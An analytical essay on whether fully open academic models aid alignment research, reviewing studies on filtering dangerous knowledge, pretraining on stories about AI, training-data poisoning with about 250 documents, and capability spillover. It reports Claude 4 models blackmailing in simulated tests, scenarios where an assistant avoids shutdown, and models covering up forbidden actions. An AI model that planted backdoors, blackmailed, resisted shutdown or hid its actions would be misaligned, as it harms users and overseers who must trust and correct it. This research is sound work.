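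Frontier companies almost never give outsiders this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training, although developers consider such information important for their own confidence in their safeguards. Some companies give selected researchers more access through dedicated programmes, but the second premise of the favourable argument was still generally accurate in early 2026.

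The analyst could classify the models used in 330 of the collection's 521 contributions. Of those 330 papers, 90% used at least one open-weight model, usually alongside closed ones. Among the most cited papers, 72% used both kinds and 13% used only open models, half the overall share. Some authors may have chosen open models because they were cheap, and the count doesn't separate company models from fully open ones. Still, the pattern suggests that researchers want a model whose internals they can study and a stronger one to compare it with.

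### Why company models may not be enough

Safety researchers can already download strong models that companies give away, such as Qwen, Kimi K3 and GPT-OSS. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) observed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight frontier models were steadily becoming more powerful, and that they allow more open research and testing than closed ones. Academic models, such as Marin's 32B model and Snowball, have usually been weaker than company models of similar size.

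I think this objection succeeds for research that needs only weights. The Singapore team would have gained little from a university's model, since Llama and Mistral were available and more people used them. Another academic model would add almost nothing to work of this kind, except some insurance in case companies stop releasing weights. Even then, researchers would keep the copies they already had, so they would fall behind the frontier gradually and have time to respond.

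The better reply is that a fully open project lets researchers train a model again with one ingredient changed. Write a finished model as

W = T(D, s)

where T is the training procedure, D is the training text and s is the random starting point. Let B(W) be how often the model shows some behaviour, such as lying to a user. The effect of a set of documents d on that behaviour is then

effect of d = B(T(D, s)) − B(T(D without d, s))

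The first term describes the model as it is, and the second describes the same model had it never been trained on those documents. With Qwen, a researcher can measure only the first term, because Alibaba has published neither the full training text nor everything needed to repeat the training run. Fine-tuning Qwen on d can't provide the second term, because it measures the effect of training a finished model on the documents, after trillions of other tokens that may already have included them.

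Suppose someone suspects that stories about deceitful machines make models more deceitful. They could train six models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, three with the stories and three without, since two runs can differ by chance. By C ≈ 6ND, each run takes 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and all six take 3.5 × 10²², about 1.4% of the compute for Marin's largest run. If the question concerns only the last tenth of training, they could start from a saved checkpoint and use about a tenth of that compute.

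This arithmetic also weakens the case for very large academic models. Experiments like this one need public text, working code and a recipe that trains smoothly, all of which a well-run project with modest models can supply. Nobody is likely to repeat Marin's 535-billion-parameter run with one ingredient removed, so it gives researchers a more capable model to examine but probably not a controlled comparison, which company models can't provide either. A few runs at intermediate sizes may be more useful for alignment research, because they can show whether an effect found in small models grows, shrinks or disappears as models get larger.

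Universities aren't the only institutions that could train fully open models. Any company could publish its full training data, and Nvidia has gone a long way towards doing so, but most companies have reasons not to. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that disclosing training data may expose a company to legal claims, and that AI developers already faced nearly 30 lawsuits over copyright. Commercial rivals could also learn from the data. Most fully open models come from nonprofits and public institutions, so the claim that academics must train them holds for this type of research, at least until more companies publish their training data.

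### How much universities contribute to alignment

A fully open model helps only if someone does good alignment research with it. Strauss and colleagues compared work from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the 1,178, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

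Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions. The companies' influence came mainly from alignment and from testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from the universities.

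The dataset understates the companies' lead because it lacks the citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, more than the 8,127 that Strauss and colleagues counted for all of Anthropic's research. But their "alignment" category includes fine-tuning on human feedback, which makes products better as well as safer, so some of the category's citations may reflect commercial usefulness. They also used a language model to sort the papers, and their sample has no nonprofits such as Ai2 or EleutherAI. The comparison shows that university safety research was plentiful but less influential than the companies' research. It does not measure how much either group reduced the danger.

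Lack of access to the best models partly explains why researchers join companies. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on these models. But Transformer notes that access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Pay matters too, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

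Universities offer independence in return. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Academics can publish findings that embarrass a developer, and if the model is fully open, others can check them.

Safety researchers disagree about how well academia suits alignment research. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that the field should become a respected academic discipline, because universities provide mentors, and peer review forces people to solve concrete problems. One commenter replied that interpretability had been a well-defined problem for years, yet Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The author answered that academics had invented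 SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's outputs. Another commenter thought that academia might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needs a solution in 10, and that pressure to publish favours small problems in current systems.

An older estimate tried to settle the matter with arithmetic. It started from roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI and multiplied by the share of their work that helps with the long-term problem:

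relevant share = L × (S + C × O)

S is the share of academic AI research on short-term safety, C is the share on capabilities, and O is the part of capabilities research that also serves short-term safety. L is the part of short-term safety research that carries over to aligning much more advanced systems. Even with such work valued at a fifth of research aimed directly at alignment, academia's estimated contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated safety community's. One critic thought the dedicated community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and that research with other aims rarely helps with the core problems. Nobody has measured L, and because it multiplies everything else, the two sides can reach almost any answer by choosing a value for it.

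People outside universities can also use the models that an open training project releases. An alignment researcher at Anthropic or a small nonprofit can retrain an Olmo model as easily as a professor can, given the compute. So universities' modest record in alignment is a reason to doubt that expanding academic research in general would help, but only a weak reason to doubt the value of a fully open model that specialists elsewhere would use.

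## What open academic models have shown about alignment

Since 2025, researchers outside the frontier companies have run several experiments like the one imagined above, retraining a model with part of its training text removed or replaced. Some of the results concern misuse and others concern alignment. Most come from models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A few hundred steps of further training can usually undo the refusals a developer has built into an open-weight model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would be harder to retrain for harmful use if its original training data contained nothing about a dangerous subject. Most of the team came from EleutherAI, the nonprofit that developed Pythia, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

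They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they compiled a list of technical terms from biology documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. A looser filter, used only in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

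The team used a public multiple-choice test on related biology as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the four options together.

On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance in other subjects did not measurably drop. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly broke those safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing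 dangerous.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding one of the older safeguards prevented this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not many for a determined attacker. They think collecting good enough data would be the harder part, since the biology data and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

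The team also tried adding false biology to the training text, because Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. The false text did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which a model gets from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Deception is also a general tendency, so *Deep Ignorance* is much better evidence about preventing misuse than about alignment.

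### How text about AI affects a model's behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about deceitful machines teach models to behave the same way, a suspected effect that some researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. The work came from Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, with co-authors at Cambridge, Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

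The team compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training data about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of documents. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well under pressure for the other.

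The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose what an AI assistant would do from one aligned and one misaligned option. The misaligned option was always tempting, for example because it let the assistant avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbook material for which the team had written no documents. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

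| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing ordinary text about AI lowered both rates, so that text had made the models worse. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The extra bad examples had a small effect, and they had no effect on the scenarios without matching documents.

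Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same post-training, based on the public recipe for Olmo 3. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. The version that had read about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it. The versions trained on good examples lost an average of two to four points on tests of general ability.

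Most of the benefit came from documents added late in training. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of its training chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. Developers can therefore try the method without starting again, and researchers could have found much of the practical result by training an ordinary open-weight model a little further. They needed to train from scratch only to show that the ordinary text was harmful.

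The models in these tests only chose between two written options, which is very different from acting, and Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for more realistic trials. They had the resources for only one run of each version, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. The 36-point drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but the six-point rise might be. Other groups have faced the same limit. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested a related question on small models and artificial data, because repeating the test in natural language with enough runs would have required too much compute.

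### How many corrupted documents it takes

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker could plant documents that give a model a back door. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents in the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and used three random starting points for each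 combination, for a total of 72 models. The back door, which made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless and easy to measure.

A hundred documents were too few. With 250, the back door worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of corrupted text is

share = n × t / D

where n is the number of corrupted documents, t is their average length in tokens, and D is the number of training tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. Only n seemed to matter much.

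The team also tested whether the density of corrupted documents in the training data mattered. Training a new model for every arrangement would have been expensive, so they used Pythia. EleutherAI had published both its checkpoints and the internal state of the training algorithm, so the team could resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point exactly as EleutherAI would have. Three hundred steps, about a five-hundredth of a full run, were enough for a comparison. This time the back door made the model switch from English to German, and again the number of corrupted documents mattered most. The effect faded slowly when the model was then trained on clean text.

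A developer therefore cannot count on a huge dataset to dilute an attack. But the pretraining experiments did not test whether 250 documents could make a model behave dangerously. Souly and colleagues studied back doors that unlock harmful answers only in their fine-tuning experiments, where the absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

### Tracing answers to the training text

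Retraining can show how a set of documents affected a model, but researchers first have to guess which documents to change. With open training data, they can search for candidates.

The early work was on memorisation. In 2023, EleutherAI's researchers counted a passage as memorised if a Pythia model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Because they knew each model's training data and its order, they could check whether passages seen late in training were more likely to be memorised, and found that the order made little difference. They also used small models to predict what the largest one would memorise, but the predictions missed many of the passages it did memorise.

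Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the full training text of Ai2's Olmo models while a user waits. The largest model's training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool's index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. Finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion sorted entries takes about 42 steps, because each step halves the part still to be searched.

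The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training text. It keeps the most unusual ones, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. This takes four and a half seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. In one example, Olmo solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one step, a calculation ending in 210, word for word in the post-training data.

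Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer. The tool also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared the tool with another method on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on very short passages but fell far behind the other method on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the match.

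Liu and colleagues' examples cover facts, creative phrases and arithmetic. A model can learn to deceive without repeating a sentence from its training text, so a search for exact matches is unlikely to explain why it deceives. Tracing has so far helped people check what models write more than it has helped alignment research.

### Whether the work needed academic models

The table shows what each study took from open projects. The compute figures come from C ≈ 6ND and cover new pretraining only.

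| Study | New pretraining compute (FLOP) | What it took from open projects |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2.3 × 10²² for each full run | Public training text, Pythia's architecture |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.8 × 10²² for three full runs | The unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, Olmo 3's post-training data |
| Souly and colleagues | 2.5 × 10²³ for 72 models | Pythia's checkpoints and training state |
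| Liu and colleagues | None | Olmo's complete training text |

A frontier company could have done any of this. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours, which xAI's Colossus supplies every six minutes. Anthropic helped run the poisoning study and could presumably have done it alone.

Companies might not have published the results themselves. Several had mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data at about the time of *Deep Ignorance*, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how, or how it judged the result. The academic work added little to what the companies knew about the idea, but it gave everyone else a tested method, the models to check it on and an account of what went wrong.

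*Alignment Pretraining* is the best evidence that open research has produced a benefit that would not otherwise have existed. Tice and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that the paper "would not have materialised" without open work by EleutherAI, Ai2 and two companies, Zyphra and Hugging Face. This reliance is easy to trace. O'Brien's team had already released one of the paper's four models, and Tice's team did not have to write its own training software or collect its own web text.

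None of the four studies needed an academic model close to the frontier. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the tracing work had 32 billion. All the new training in the table's third row took about a tenth of the compute of Marin's 535-billion-parameter run. So far, the published work supports the earlier argument that modest, well-documented projects are enough for such experiments.

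### Whether the results hold for frontier models

The favourable argument also needs such findings to hold for frontier models and to reach their developers.

The poisoning result gives the best grounds for extrapolation because the number of corrupted documents needed stayed roughly constant across model sizes. But the experiments were far below frontier scale. Marin's largest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and 250 corrupted documents would make up a share of that text about 70 times smaller than in the biggest experiment. That might still be enough to poison the model, but the experiments don't establish this.

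The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. In their review of safeguards for open-weight models, Casper and colleagues cite work that found one form of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers often don't report how much text they removed, which makes filters hard to compare. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a filter that misses a few documents might protect a small model but fail on a large one. Casper and colleagues consider this an open question.

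OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, directly tested *Alignment Pretraining* using the documents that Tice and colleagues had released. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining that uses selected text. OpenAI made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and the third skipped this step. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out its usual safety training so that it would not hide the effect.

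On the multiple-choice scenarios from the original study, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. Seven other tests used conversations, including real ChatGPT exchanges likely to provoke deception. The version trained on text about good AI and the version trained on text about bad AI did about equally well on five of these tests, and the bad-AI version behaved better on one of the other two. When the models worked as agents, with chances to cheat on coding tasks or break rules in secret, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly.

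The main finding therefore mostly failed to transfer, but one odd result did seem to carry over. In the conversation tests, both versions trained on documents about AI alignment did at least as well as the one that was not, whichever kind of document was used. Tice and colleagues saw a similarly strange improvement after post-training. OpenAI suggests that any training on the subject may make it more prominent in the model, so that later training works better. The company called its results preliminary. It tested only one set of documents, added late in training, and does not rule out that other documents or an earlier start would work.

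Anthropic had more success with a related method. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in the simulated-company tests mentioned earlier. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that safety training had not prepared the models to act as agents, so they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI behaves, much of it probably from science fiction. Models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which fits that explanation.

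Training the model on similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well as the best of these training sets with a small fraction of the text, and the resulting model also did better in a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

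Anthropic's result supports the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining* that documents can change how a model behaves in situations they don't describe. It does not show that the particular documents OpenAI tested would work. Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted Claude to have, and Anthropic combined them with other safety training, which OpenAI had deliberately left out. Either difference could explain why one company succeeded and the other did not. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand, which suggests that the content of the documents matters a good deal.

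Even Anthropic's results need caution. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with the company's small and medium-sized models, and say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now spends much of its time investigating incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A 7-billion-parameter model that can barely use tools won't reproduce those failures, even if its training data is open.

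### Whether companies have used the findings

None of these studies documents a frontier developer changing how it trains its models because of open academic work. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but the paper traces that change to problems the company found in its own audits of Claude 4. *Alignment Pretraining* is unlikely to have prompted the change, because Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write their test questions, so the model was finished before their study was. Anthropic has also studied a way to confine knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to parts of a model that it can switch off. This work has a similar aim to *Deep Ignorance*, but that doesn't show that the paper influenced it.

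Companies seldom explain where their training methods come from, so academic work may have influenced them without leaving a public trace. The clearest sign of their interest is that OpenAI used its own compute to test an outside group's idea within months of publication. This was easy because the documents were public. OpenAI found that this version of the method did little for a model much closer to the ones it sells, and it published the result, so the academics could learn from it too.

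## How published training methods spread to other developers

OpenAI adopted the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, and a company can adopt a published training method just as easily. Most training methods make models more capable without making them safer. Capability spillover is the gain in general capability that research gives developers, intended or not. The argument that academic participation hurts AI safety starts from the premise that academic scaling research produces a lot of this spillover.

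### Measuring an efficiency gain

The efficiency gain of a training method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss:

g = C_old / C_new

If a training method has a gain (g) of 2, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would have needed twice as much under the old method. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the compute actually used multiplied by g.

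Marin has published such a figure. Hall reported that its mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters achieved a speedup over the dense Delphi recipe of 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times in practice. The theoretical figure presumably counts only arithmetic, while the practical one also includes the time chips spend waiting for data. The practical figure is more useful because developers pay for chips by the hour.

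In a 2024 study of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central estimate, about 2.7-fold a year, the whole field would take nearly 16 months to achieve a 3.6-fold gain.

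The Marin team measured the gain against its own earlier recipe, and companies had already been training mixture-of-experts models for years, so the result doesn't mean Marin put the field 16 months ahead. How much a published method helps another developer depends on what that developer was already doing, which the published figure doesn't measure.

### Methods that reached company models

FlashAttention is the clearest case of companies adopting a method developed at a university. Standard attention software wrote a full table of comparisons between tokens to a chip's main memory and read it back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit in the chip's much faster internal memory, and gets the same result.

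Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) used FlashAttention to train a small version of GPT-2 in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using Hugging Face's software. Training was at most 1.7 times faster than with Nvidia's better-tuned software. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) made training up to 1.3 times faster again. Neither version counts as an efficiency gain under the strict definition, because the model still needs about the same amount of arithmetic. Both save chip time, which is as much a cost to developers as arithmetic is.

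Other developers quickly adopted FlashAttention. The Abu Dhabi institute that trained the Falcon models wrote its own version, and reported in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) that FlashAttention was the main reason its training ran faster. Meta used it for Llama 3. OpenAI cites it in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). According to *Triton for MTIA* (2026), Meta now also runs a version in production on chips it designed.

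PagedAttention, which Berkeley researchers published in 2023 with a program called vLLM, makes language models cheaper to run. A model writing an answer stores a record of every earlier token. Older software reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each conversation and wasted much of it. PagedAttention splits the record into small blocks that can be stored anywhere in memory, so one chip can serve more users at once. *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (2025) describes PagedAttention as widely used in the software that runs language models, and OpenAI's instructions for running GPT-OSS include vLLM as an option. PagedAttention also speeds up reinforcement learning, since the model has to write many answers during training.

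Direct preference optimization (DPO) came from Stanford in 2023. Developers had been tuning models on people's preferences by training a second model to predict which answers people would like, then using reinforcement learning to make the first model score well with it. DPO skips both steps and directly trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model can drift from where it started. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and Alibaba used it for Qwen 2.5, according to their technical reports.

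Muon is a good example of open research, but it is harder to credit to universities. It is an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in 2024, during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The American company Arcee later used it to train the model described in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

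### Reasoning models in 2025

Academics also reproduced reasoning models soon after companies introduced them. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, and OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published a training method and the weights for a comparable model, R1, in January 2025.

Within two weeks, researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and Ai2 posted s1, a reasoning model. They collected 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's models, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. When the model began to end its reasoning too early, their software added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work and correct mistakes. The model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. Around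 the same time, a group at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to reason through a number puzzle for less than $30.

The method behind these models was valuable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using roughly 10 times the pretraining compute. But the academics didn't add much to what leading companies such as OpenAI could do. The s1 team relied on Google's model for the reasoning and Alibaba's for most of the ability, and DeepSeek had already published its own method. The team showed how cheap the last step is for someone who already has a strong open-weight model, which is useful mainly to small developers and hobbyists.

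### How much progress comes from academia

Nobody seems to have measured the academic share of efficiency gains. The closest thing is a catalogue by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that wants to restrict this kind of research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and labelled each by sector. Seven are academic, or 19%:

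- FlashAttention
- AdamW, an optimizer
- RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady size
- byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens
- context parallelism, which spreads a long text over many chips
- warp specialization, which divides work within a chip
- finishing training on high-quality data

By comparison, academics write most of the papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models from academia and 1,425 from industry. The two samples differ, but academics evidently produce a much larger share of the literature than of the methods that developers of large models adopt.

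The 19% is a rough figure. Barnett covered only pretraining and only two developers, so the figure leaves out DPO and anything OpenAI or Anthropic keeps private. Some labels are also debatable, such as listing a method for calculating with 8-bit numbers as industry work when its lead author was at the University of Washington. Credit also depends on how far back you look. Google invented the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, but academics had introduced the attention mechanism it relies on three years earlier.

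A count also treats every method as equally important. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each method's contribution in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The MIT-led group removed individual components from a small modern model and found that all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, together accounted for less than a 10-fold gain at that scale.

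They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, the gain was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, they could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold:

3,360 ≈ 352 × 3.7 × 2.6

The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which Google published, accounts for the factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which DeepMind published, accounts for the factor of 3.7. Everything else in the calculation, from academics and companies combined, accounts for a factor of 2.6.

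If that is right, academic methods have played a small part in pretraining progress. But Epoch AI points out that the calculation extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left out methods that save time without reducing arithmetic, such as FlashAttention, and did not test datasets themselves.

Datasets may matter more than all the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and the newer datasets a 12-fold gain. The newest recipe was Ai2's OLMo 2. Universities have contributed to data too. The last academic item in Barnett's catalogue comes from DataComp-LM, a large project on choosing training text, which estimated a 10-fold gain from its dataset.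 Both dataset estimates come from models far below the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

Academic publications may therefore spread capabilities most when they release a cleaned dataset with the code that produced it. Such a release may help a small developer more than a clever change to the architecture, but researchers also need it for controlled alignment experiments. Marin's effect is probably modest, because it assembled its training text from open datasets that other developers could already download.

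Estimates of the overall rate are also uncertain. Epoch AI collected estimates for pretraining with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote up that collection and led the 2024 study, now guesses about 10-fold a year for all of training. At that rate, Marin's 3.6-fold gain would equal less than seven months of progress instead of 16. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that even estimates that agree can measure different things, such as the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

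### Who gains from a published method

Suppose a leading company has 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run, about what Grok 4 took, and a smaller developer has 10²⁴. A university then publishes a method with a gain of 3.6 that both can use. The outcome depends on whether the leader already had the method.

| | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method new to both: before | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
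| Method new to both: after | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 |
| Leader had it in secret: before | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| Leader had it in secret: after | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 |

If a published training method is new to both the leading developer and a follower, the frontier moves forward and the leader's relative advantage stays the same. If the leader already had the method, the frontier doesn't move, but the follower closes much of the gap, which may affect how careful the leader is.

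The leader may also have something that already provides part of the gain g. If that part is h, publication advances the frontier by a factor of g/h and shrinks the ratio by a factor of h. With h = 2, for example, the frontier advances by a factor of 1.8 and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 500. The product of the two factors is always g. When the follower lacks a method and both can use it, the full gain is therefore divided between advancing the frontier and shrinking the ratio, and what the leader already knows determines the split. Publication changes nothing only if the follower has the method too.

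Leading companies don't reveal h, but indirect evidence suggests it is often large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. After allowing for compute and release date, they found that every major developer got more from its compute than small developers did, from 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek to about 60 times as much for Microsoft. Some of this advantage comes from private data or from training small models on the output of larger ones, which an academic paper on methods wouldn't give away. Still, the size of the advantage suggests that academic publications help followers catch up more often than they push the frontier forward.

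Private gains can also be much larger than Marin's. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic announced that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars. A university that independently found and published a similar recipe would spread capabilities far more than any academic project described so far.

The example assumes that a method helps both developers equally, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most important methods gave larger gains to developers with more compute. If the new method gave the follower a 3.6-fold gain and the leader a 5-fold gain, publishing it would raise the ratio between them from 500 to almost 700 and also move the frontier further.

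In both cases in the table, the follower can train a better model than before. That matters to governments that want to control dangerous models by monitoring large training runs. As *The Closing Window* (2026) explains, each fall in the compute needed for a dangerous model forces regulators to lower the monitoring threshold, until the run fits on a cluster too small to monitor. DeepSeek-V3 shows how much compute a follower can save. It took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on superior chips and was no better. But academic research played a small part in that saving. Only three of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3 are academic, and the newest dates from 2017. DeepSeek developed five of the others itself, and most of the rest came from other companies.

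### Whether companies would have found the methods anyway

Defenders of academic research can reply that a company would soon have found the same method. FlashAttention partly supports this argument. In December 2021, five months before FlashAttention, two Google researchers, Rabe and Staats, published a way to compute attention without storing the full table. Their method saved memory but not much time, and a university team turned the idea into something faster. Without that team, somebody at a company would probably have done the same within a year or two, though nobody can know.

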